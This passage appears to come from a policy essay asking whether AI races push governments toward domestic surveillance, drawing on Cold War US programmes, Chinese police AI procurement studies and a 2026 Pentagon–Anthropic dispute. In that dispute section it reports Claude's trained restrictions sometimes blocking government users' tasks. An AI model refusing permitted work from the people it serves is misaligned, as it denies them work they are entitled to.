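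Ordinary production had done much more damage. According to a later government-funded reconstruction, Hanford released more than 500,000 curies of radioactive iodine in 1945, nearly 70 times as much as the Green Run. Its operators were in a hurry to make plutonium, so they cooled the fuel only briefly, and the plant had no filters. This resembles the trade-off in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which racing teams give up safety for speed. But Germany was already close to defeat, and much of the hurry in 1945 came from the war with Japan rather than from competition to build the bomb first.

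In 1995, a presidential advisory committee reported on nearly 4,000 radiation experiments that the U.S. government had sponsored on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses that were unlikely to cause harm. In one of the worst, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how much the body retains and set safety limits for bomb workers. Almost none of the patients appear to have known. Officials often kept such work secret for reasons unrelated to the Soviet Union. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission told staff not to release documents on human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

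These people suffered because the government valued plutonium, or information about it, above their safety. A government that sorts census cards to remove a minority, by contrast, wants power over the people themselves. An AI race could cause the first kind of harm without the second, for example if a hospital system used an unsafe model because officials feared falling behind. Secrecy hid both kinds of harm from the people affected, often for decades.

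| Programme | Began | The public learned of it | Years in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing of names from the census | 1943 | 2007 | 64 |
| SHAMROCK | 1945 | 1975 | 30 |
| Green Run | 1949 | 1986 | 37 |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | 15 |
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | 2006 in the press, 2013 in official documents | 5 or 12 |

Soviet spies had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb within months of its first test, while people who lived downwind of the Hanford plutonium plant waited 37 years to learn about the Green Run, a deliberate release of radioactive iodine in 1949. Expiry dates in laws did more than secrecy rules to protect citizens. The government's power to use confidential census records ended when the wartime law lapsed, and a deadline in the phone records law forced Congress to vote in 2015. SHAMROCK, which collected international telegrams, had no such deadline and continued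 for 30 years after the war.

### When rivalry widened rights and public services

Competition with the Soviet Union also helped Black Americans win civil rights. The legal historian Mary Dudziak shows in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that Soviet propaganda about American racism worried US diplomats, who were trying to win allies in Asia and Africa. In its 1952 brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that segregation was damaging American foreign policy. After the court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, the government's Voice of America quickly broadcast the news around the world.

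But concern for America's reputation could also lead to censorship. The State Department took away the singer Paul Robeson's passport in 1950, partly because he criticised American racism while abroad. Dudziak argues that the Cold War made some reforms possible but narrowed what activists could safely demand, and that the government sometimes cared more about the country's image than about actual conditions. The civil rights movement would have existed without the Soviet Union, though nobody can say how much longer it would have taken to win reforms.

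Wars that require mass armies have sometimes led states to tax the rich more heavily. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that when governments drafted ordinary men, voters demanded a comparable sacrifice from the wealthy. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage compare countries that mobilised for the First World War with countries that did not, which makes a general trend towards higher taxes a less likely explanation. Voters cannot make the same argument about an AI race, which needs data centres and a few thousand researchers rather than a mass army.

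*Education and Military Rivalry* (2012), by Philippe Aghion, Torsten Persson and Dorothee Rouzet, uses about 150 years of data for European countries and postwar data for many others. Countries invested more in education when they faced military threats, and the response was stronger in democracies. France, for example, made primary school free and compulsory in the decade or so after Prussia defeated it in 1871. Literate soldiers and workers were clearly valuable to a state with a dangerous neighbour, but schools can also teach obedience, so more schooling doesn't necessarily mean more freedom.

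These findings agree with an older idea in political science, which *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* describes as a kind of contract in which citizens give the state more money and authority in return for security and other public goods. The same threat can therefore increase both public services and repression. Artabe and colleagues found that state capacity grew under threat but offset little of the additional abuse.

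### How much of this applies to an AI race

Almost all of the evidence is about wars, disputed territory or terrorism. Even the peacetime rivals that Bak and colleagues studied generally had reason to fear an attack, and the study doesn't separate competition over technology from the danger of war. The United States and China compete over technology and could also go to war, so it will be hard to tell whether any new repression comes from AI competition or from tension over Taiwan.

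The dates alone cannot show whether the Soviet bomb of 1949, which ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, led to more repression in the United States. American controls on suspected communists did tighten afterwards. In September 1950, Congress passed an act that required communist organisations to register and allowed the government to detain suspected subversives in an emergency. But the act also followed the confession of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs and came three months after the Korean War began. President Truman had already ordered loyalty checks on federal employees in March 1947, when only the United States had the bomb.

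Sputnik is a slightly cleaner case because the Soviet satellite, launched in October 1957, embarrassed the United States technologically without killing anyone, although it also showed that Soviet rockets could probably reach American cities. The main domestic effect of losing that part of the race was more money for education. Congress responded in 1958 with the National Defense Education Act, which paid for science, mathematics and language teaching and lent money to students. Borrowers had to swear that they did not support any organisation that wanted to overthrow the government, until Congress dropped this requirement in 1962. Sputnik can't explain COINTELPRO, which had begun the year before.

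The American surveillance cases are also a biased sample, because historians know about them through leaks, burglaries and investigations into abuse. There is no comparable list of times when a government had a useful technology and a frightening enemy but did not use the technology against its own citizens. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often democracies under external threat do what the American government did.

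The historical record could understate the danger from AI because earlier machines left more of the work of repression to people. The Census Bureau's machines could count people by block, but soldiers still had to remove them from their homes. The NSA could search telegrams for a name by computer in the 1960s, but analysts had to read the results, and AI can already do much of that reading.

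## Evidence from China

China is a useful place to look for a link between AI competition and domestic deployment, because it is a leading competitor and its police publish many of their contracts. Economists who studied these contracts found that local police bought more AI after local unrest, and that the contracts also helped the companies that won them. China's main surveillance programmes began before its government declared AI a field of international competition.

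### Police bought more AI after unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined two sets of records. The first contained 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, which a global database extracted from news reports. The second contained almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 that police and other security agencies signed with makers of facial recognition software. In one 2018 contract, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

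The study compared prefectures, the level of government below provinces. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (18 incidents), its security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations (roughly 0.7 contracts) in the next quarter. The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have reacted to it rather than prepared for it.

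A prefecture might have both protests and new police software for some other reason, such as a building boom that angers residents and raises local revenue. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to rule this out. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it otherwise gives the police no obvious reason to buy facial recognition. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, because on most days nobody was planning a protest. It predicted unrest better on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, so the researchers combined weather with protests elsewhere.

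With this method, the estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. But the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 different splits was 0.24. The smaller figure is probably the better estimate, and it is close to the result of the simple comparison.

The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This suggests that they meant to use the software and that it was already replacing some of the people a government depends on for surveillance.

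### Whether the software reduced protests

Police buy AI where they expect unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less police AI could make the software appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues asked if weather that usually brings people out to protest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect by about a quarter, and having more cameras as well cut it by at least half. Cameras without AI made no difference. AI bought by agencies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, so the result probably isn't explained just by some prefectures being richer or better run.

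This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases. The weather was random, but the amount of AI each police force owned was not. Prefectures that bought a lot of AI may also have recruited informers or pressured organisers' families. The study controlled for police hiring but had no data on these other methods.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, casts doubt on whether these systems can show a government what its people think. The article argues that people who fear the state hide their opinions, so software trained on their behaviour learns from evasive and censored signals. It also points to the harm from false alarms, such as when the software misidentifies a neighbour.

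Suppose that 1,000 of the 10 million people in Belmar's capital are planning a protest. The police have software that flags 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would list about 11,000 people, fewer than one in ten of whom would be planning to protest. A government that didn't mind questioning 10,000 innocent people might still use the list. Software can also deter people from protesting without predicting protests, if they know that it can identify them afterwards.

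### What the suppliers gained

Beraja and colleagues then looked at companies whose first government contract came from police in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years, these companies had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 50 percent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The companies had shown no unusual growth before the contract.

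Any government customer brings money and connections, so the study also compared police contracts with contracts from other agencies in the same places. In the basic comparison, police contracts led to about ten more products than other contracts did. After adjusting for the company's size and the contract's value, the difference fell to four and was too imprecise to rule out zero. That adjustment may remove part of the effect, since large contracts are one way police purchases help a company.

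Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested another possible benefit, access to footage from street cameras. They compared companies whose first police contract came from a prefecture with many cameras per person to those whose first came from a prefecture with few. All of the companies had the police as a customer, so the comparison should mostly isolate the effect of the data. After three years, the companies with access to more data had released 1.9 more commercial products, equal to 20 percent of their output before the contract, and 2.9 more products for government.

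The companies with more data were older and better funded, but they hadn't been growing faster before the contract, and adjusting for these differences barely changed the result. The extra data was probably not the main benefit of a contract, because companies in prefectures with few cameras also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years. Some of those products might have appeared without a contract.

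The purchases after unrest suggest that control was a motive, but the suppliers also got better at making commercial products. Control and competitiveness can therefore support each other, whether or not the government planned this.

Even so, the benefit to China's position in AI may be small. Both studies cover only facial recognition, and neither can show whether police demand drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman warned in a 2021 working paper, an earlier version of the second study, that demand from surveillance states could distort innovation in this way. China trails the United States by months in general-purpose models, which street footage does little to improve. Beraja and colleagues say that China's AI innovation does not come mainly from repression, and that China's political stability does not yet depend mainly on AI.

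### Buyers abroad

Police demand at home may also have helped Chinese companies sell abroad. *AI-tocracy* reports that suppliers with police contracts from prefectures with recent unrest were three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than suppliers to other agencies in the same prefectures. But only about 1 percent of companies with such contracts exported.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215. The two countries' customers were governed differently, based on the average number of deals per importing country.

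| Importing countries | Deals with China | Deals with the United States | Deals with all exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

Strong democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, partly because they tend to be richer. Relative to their imports of other advanced technology, however, autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI, especially from China. They bought more of it from China in years of domestic unrest, when their political institutions also tended to weaken. Strong democracies showed no such pattern.

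The dataset draws most of its deals from company announcements and news reports, which show what a company sold but not what the buyer did with it. It includes sales to private firms and a security system for a bridge. It also counts deals rather than their value, so a national camera network counts the same as a small pilot project.

Most of these buyers, including Laos, which bought a "safe city" system from Huawei in 2015, have no prospect of competing at the AI frontier. Governments can evidently want surveillance AI without being in an AI race, and some buy it after unrest, as Chinese prefectures do.

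### Why these studies can't rule out rivalry

None of these studies shows that competition with the United States caused China's purchases, and their designs could not have detected it. *AI-tocracy* compares prefectures in the same quarter, which removes anything that affects them all equally. If Beijing had ordered every police force to buy one extra AI system each quarter to help China compete, purchases would have risen by the same amount everywhere. The gap between troubled and quiet prefectures, and therefore the study's estimate, would not have changed.

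Rivalry could therefore explain part of the national increase even though unrest explains part of the difference between prefectures. Beraja and colleagues report that police AI contracts grew steadily from 2013. That growth shows no jump when competition intensified, but cheaper and better software could also have produced it. Their contract data end in 2019, three years before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

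### What came before the rivalry

The programmes' timing is a better test of what caused them. If AI competition had prompted them, they would have started after Chinese leaders began to see AI as a contest.

| Date | Control at home | Competition in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2000 | Police begin building national databases under the Golden Shield project | |
| 2005 | The Skynet street camera programme begins | |
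| 2014 | Government bodies already have 1,899 facial recognition contracts | |
| 2015 | Central agencies call for camera coverage of all key public areas by 2020 | |
| 2016 | Xinjiang's police begin building a system that flags people for investigation | Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beats a leading Go player |
| June 2017 | The Xinjiang system lists 24,412 people as suspicious in one week | |
| July 2017 | | China publishes its national AI plan |
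| October 2019 | | The United States restricts exports to Chinese surveillance companies |
| October 2022 | | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips |
| August 2023 | Rules on public chatbots take effect | |
| June 2025 | Rules on facial recognition take effect | |

The Xinjiang system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' visits, and picks out people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' phone app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that the system flagged lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or rarely speaking to neighbours. Many of its rules were simple, such as investigating a driver whose car belonged to someone else. The system therefore depended less on advanced AI than on the amount of data it held and the number of officers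 who acted on it.

Of the 24,412 people named in June 2017, officials sent 15,683 to "education and training" centres and criminally detained another 706, according to police documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The government published its national AI plan a month later, so the plan can't have been the reason for building the system.

Chinese officials cited terrorism instead. Riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009. In 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, and a bombing in Urumqi killed dozens more. In 2019 the government said it had arrested 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, and it described the detention centres as vocational schools. The attacks don't explain why police needed to investigate people for using a lot of electricity. In 2022 the United Nations human rights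 office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects this conclusion.

American companies also helped build China's surveillance system. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that IBM and other firms had sold technology for it to Chinese police over many years. A government that saw surveillance as a way to beat the United States in AI would have had less reason to rely on American suppliers.

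The timing is stronger evidence against AI rivalry as a cause of surveillance than against foreign threats in general. The Communist Party worried about Western influence well before language models became a concern. In 2013 an internal party notice, known as Document No. 9, warned officials about constitutional democracy, independent media and other ideas it associated with the West. That fear could have encouraged surveillance even without an AI race.

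China's 2017 national AI plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and also said it would be indispensable for maintaining social stability. From then on, officials could cite either purpose for the same purchase, which makes their motives after 2017 much harder to separate.

Surveillance also made the rivalry worse. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and other Chinese companies because of their role in surveillance in Xinjiang. The surveillance came first in this case, so even if surveillance and American restrictions increased together, that would not show that the restrictions caused the surveillance.

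### Language models in policing and censorship

No study of language models is comparable to the work on facial recognition. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of leaks, procurement records and AI companies' reports about their users. It shows more clearly what officials and contractors tried to build than how well those systems worked.

TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (2025) describes a database of 133,000 pieces of text for a system that used a language model to find sensitive material on topics including Taiwan, rural poverty and corrupt police. One text used an old saying about monkeys scattering when a tree falls, which a list of banned words would probably miss but a language model could recognise as a comment on losing power. Nobody has established who built the system or how widely it was used.

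OpenAI has found similar work among its own users. In October 2025 it said it had banned the account of a user who wanted help with a proposal for a tool that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn police about travel by Uyghurs. The user appeared to have links to the Chinese government, but the proposal is not proof that anyone built the tool. In February 2026 OpenAI described another user, apparently linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on covert campaigns against critics of the government.

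The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that Chinese institutions were using or developing AI for policing, courts and prisons. It also described work on language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, which could help officials monitor what people write. Previously, the state needed employees who could read those languages. The same models could also help with translation or education.

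These tools depend on the general-purpose models that Chinese companies built to compete with American ones. Competition may therefore have made the tools easier to deploy domestically, even where it wasn't the motive, because improving a commercial model can also improve the censorship tools that depend on it.

### Where the government has held back

China's rules for chatbots suggest that competition can also limit state control. A draft in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version three months later required them only to take effective measures to improve the data's quality, and exempted companies that didn't offer their models to the public. This fits the Carnegie Endowment's claim that China gives more weight to growth when it feels technologically vulnerable, though complaints from companies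 could have led to the same changes without foreign competition.

The final rules still required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard from 2024 sets out how companies should test this. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5 percent of those on a list it ought to answer. The second limit discourages companies from keeping their models politically safe by making them useless.

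The facial recognition rules of June 2025 mainly restrict companies and other organisations that use the technology on customers, residents or visitors. These organisations can't make a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method would work, and they can't install the equipment in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets. An organisation that stores face data on 100,000 people must register with the authorities. The government says the rules protect personal information, which many Chinese people worry about. In 2019 a law professor, Guo Bing, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had told season ticket holders to scan their faces, and a court ordered the park to delete his data.

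The rules leave the state a lot of room. They allow facial recognition in public places where necessary for public safety, which is the reason police give for their cameras. They also exempt research and algorithm training, so developers can keep improving the technology.

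## Evidence from the United States

American officials often cite competition with China in AI, but mainly as a reason to regulate companies less. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It recommends faster permits for data centres, more AI in the armed forces, and less federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules, but it does not propose surveillance of Americans.

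Opponents of state AI laws have made the same argument. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That November, President Trump wrote that China would easily catch up if 50 states kept setting their own rules. In December he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. But he exempted state rules on how a state government itself buys and uses AI from the proposed law, so a state could still limit its own police. If the administration had thought police surveillance would help it beat China, it would have had a reason to override those rules too.

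The US government's responses to Chinese models in 2026 included the April memo on distillation and the November rule on rented computing power. Both targeted Chinese developers and the companies that serve them. American AI companies have to watch their customers more closely to catch distillers, but they do so to protect their models.

Officials have occasionally linked competition with China to surveillance. In 2019, staff of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise on competing in AI, prepared slides that described state surveillance as one of the best early customers for AI and a source of China's advantage. This is the argument that police contracts help the AI industry. The commission did not recommend copying China, and its final report in 2021 called for stronger protection of privacy and civil liberties.

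China also came up when Congress debated Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search those messages for Americans' names. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, cited Chinese hackers when he urged Congress to renew the law without requiring a warrant for such searches. He was clearly using an external threat to argue for domestic surveillance, but the threat was hacking and espionage, not the prospect that China would build better AI.

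### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public account of the dispute.

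Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always included the two limits. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It said that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

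The department said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. If all such surveillance were illegal, a contractual ban would not have restricted the department any further.

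But some of it may be legal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a public statement on 26 February that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In an internal memo that later leaked, he wrote that near the end of the talks the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing bulk data. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, the department wanted to keep the option of using AI to analyse bulk data.

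Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

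Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Anthropic estimated that the penalties could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

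The department's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited the company's refusal to accept the new terms, its statements to the press, and an executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified that operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

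The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude to do, so it had no technical way to enforce the two limits.

### How far China figured in the government's case

None of the reasons Judge Lin quotes from Michael's memo concerns China. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion, citing the department's needs "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

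Competition did play a part earlier. On 9 January, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. The memo also described military AI as a race in which speed wins, and said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. In a CBS News interview during the February dispute, Michael said the department had to be prepared for what China was doing.

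This reasoning applies much better to weapons than to surveillance. If China builds drones that choose their own targets, American commanders may think they need similar ones, but monitoring Americans would not help them counter those drones. The department objected to the surveillance limit because it objected to any limit beyond the law. The dispute therefore fits the idea that a government in a hurry treats all rules on AI as obstacles, even those that do not slow it down. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a military does not want a supplier telling it what to do, which would be true even without a rival.

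Competition between American companies probably mattered more. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the order against Anthropic. Having several suppliers, which Forethought recommends, made it easier for the government to replace the one that objected.

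OpenAI's deal allowed all lawful uses but referred to existing surveillance law, and OpenAI said its own safeguards would prevent mass domestic surveillance. Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater" in his leaked memo. After days of criticism, OpenAI and the department added language that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from brokers. The written terms are close to what Anthropic had wanted. The main differences are that the word "intentional" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as a by-product, and that OpenAI accepted that the law sets the other limits.

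### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. It won in California and lost in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | A 2018 law on technology purchases |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its use |
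| Why the government acted | To make an example of a public critic | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the government, by 2 votes to 1 |

Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She thought the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and officials later discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier, so her ruling did not give Anthropic a right to impose its limits.

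In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority found it enough that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had sometimes stopped government users from completing tasks, even though Anthropic meant well. Judge Lin had examined the main example, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority's point is still reasonable, because the department will need new versions of any model it uses and the developer will decide how to train them. But this is true of every AI company, and by August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

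Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was meant for deceptive acts such as sabotage, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement could face the same threat. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also notes that the government might now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions get in its way.

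Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

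At the start of December 2026, the California ruling still blocked the government-wide ban, but the department could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and complained about the company's limits on weapons development and battlefield management. He did not mention surveillance in the remarks it quotes.

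### Amodei's limit and the objections to it

Amodei had argued in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves against autocracies, and should use it in every way except those that would make them more like their opponents. He would completely ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He considers autonomous weapons a legitimate means of defence that needs strong safeguards. Because AI could make legal forms of surveillance far more powerful, he also suggests new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

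He accepts the race but wants to stop it from changing how the leading state treats its own people. The main practical weakness of his position is that someone has to enforce this limit. Anthropic tried to enforce one through a contract that covered surveillance but not propaganda, and lost the customer.

The main objection from the government's side is that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. This argument is strong against a company that might cut off its software during a battle. It is weaker against limits that both sides know before they sign, because the government can decline the contract,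 and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it do so.

Civil liberties groups mostly supported Anthropic, but some don't want to rely on companies either. EFF, which campaigns for digital rights, welcomed the August ruling in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026). It had argued in March that people's privacy should not depend on the decisions of a few powerful people. A new chief executive could drop Anthropic's limits, and a competitor could decline to adopt them.

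Amodei's limit also protects only people at home. Anthropic's terms let agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, which can include messages between foreigners and Americans. A government can later use that kind of collection to spy on its own citizens, as the United States did with the telegrams it collected under Project SHAMROCK.

Critics of racing object to the other half of his position. If Katzke and Futerman are right that racing would itself concentrate power at home, a ban on mass surveillance would address only one of the ways that power could harm Americans.

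### Where AI use on people has grown

The Anthropic dispute was about potential government uses of AI, but the government's actual use has grown most clearly in immigration enforcement. Contract records, leaked documents and news reports describe most of the uses below and the purposes officials gave for them.

| Agency | Use | Became public | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | ImmigrationOS, software from Palantir under a contract worth about $30 million | 2025 | Choosing people to deport and tracking departures |
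| ICE and Border Patrol | Mobile Fortify, a phone app for face recognition | 2025 | Checking identity and immigration status |
| Border Patrol | Licence plate cameras, with an algorithm that flags unusual routes | 2025 | Stopping smuggling and trafficking |
| State Department | AI-assisted review of foreign students' social media | 2025 | Finding supporters of Hamas |
| New Orleans police | Live face recognition alerts from a private camera network | 2025 | Finding wanted suspects |
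| Customs and Border Protection, and ICE | Phone location data bought from brokers | 2020 | Border and immigration enforcement |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Internet traffic records bought from brokers | 2024 | Cybersecurity |

In five of the seven cases, the reason is immigration or crime, so they do not support the hypothesis that competition leads to domestic deployment. The review of students' posts concerns a foreign threat, but from a militant group rather than a rival in AI. The NSA's purchases come closest to supporting the hypothesis, because Chinese hackers are among the dangers the agency defends against. But those hackers would be a danger even if China had no advanced AI models.

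An agency might not state all its motives. But competition with China is a popular argument in Washington, so an agency that could plausibly use it to win money or legal powers would have little reason to hide it. The location data purchases also began well before ChatGPT made AI competition a central political issue.

Mobile Fortify and the plate cameras fit a different argument, that agencies turn outward-facing tools on people inside the country. The news site 404 Media reported that Mobile Fortify compares faces with a system that Customs and Border Protection built to check travellers entering and leaving the country. Agents now use the app on streets far from any border. According to documents that 404 Media obtained, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. The Associated Press found that the Border Patrol has plate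 cameras deep inside the country, and that local police sometimes stop drivers its algorithm has flagged. Both tools were originally meant for border control, which the government would have wanted even without a rival in AI.

Competition with China did lead to one attempt to control people inside the United States. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or studying in critical fields. Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The visa policy concerned who could study in the country and didn't depend on AI.

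### Which checks have held

The courts have protected speech better than privacy. Judge Lin protected Anthropic after it had criticised the government, and in September 2025 another federal judge ruled that the administration's policy of deporting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. But neither Anthropic ruling decided whether the government may use AI to analyse data about millions of Americans. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Agencies maintain that the ruling doesn't apply when they buy similar data from a broker.

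Congress has come close to closing this gap. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to require a court order for such purchases, but the bill died without a Senate vote. The same month, a proposal to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages under Section 702 failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

Internal oversight has had temporary effects. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies had broken privacy rules when they bought and used location data. One employee had used the data to track co-workers. ICE stopped buying such data, but 404 Media reported in 2025 that it had started again.

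State and city laws have done more, although they generally can't bind federal agents. In 2025 Montana became the first state to stop its police from buying data that would otherwise require a warrant. An Illinois law on biometric data led to a 2022 settlement in which Clearview AI, a face recognition company, agreed to stop selling its database to most private US companies, and not to sell to Illinois police for five years. But these laws do little if they aren't enforced. New Orleans restricted face recognition in 2022, but its police still received live alerts until shortly before the Washington Post exposed the practice in 2025.

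Anthropic kept its terms despite serious consequences, but they no longer affect most of the department's work because the department is replacing Claude. A contractual limit also depends on the company's ability to notice violations, and Anthropic could not see how the department used its models.

Protest by staff has had some success. OpenAI added the ban on intentional domestic surveillance after criticism from staff and customers. The ban covers data bought from brokers, so OpenAI's contract now restricts a practice that Congress has left legal. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, even though their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, and OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over OpenAI's deal with the department.
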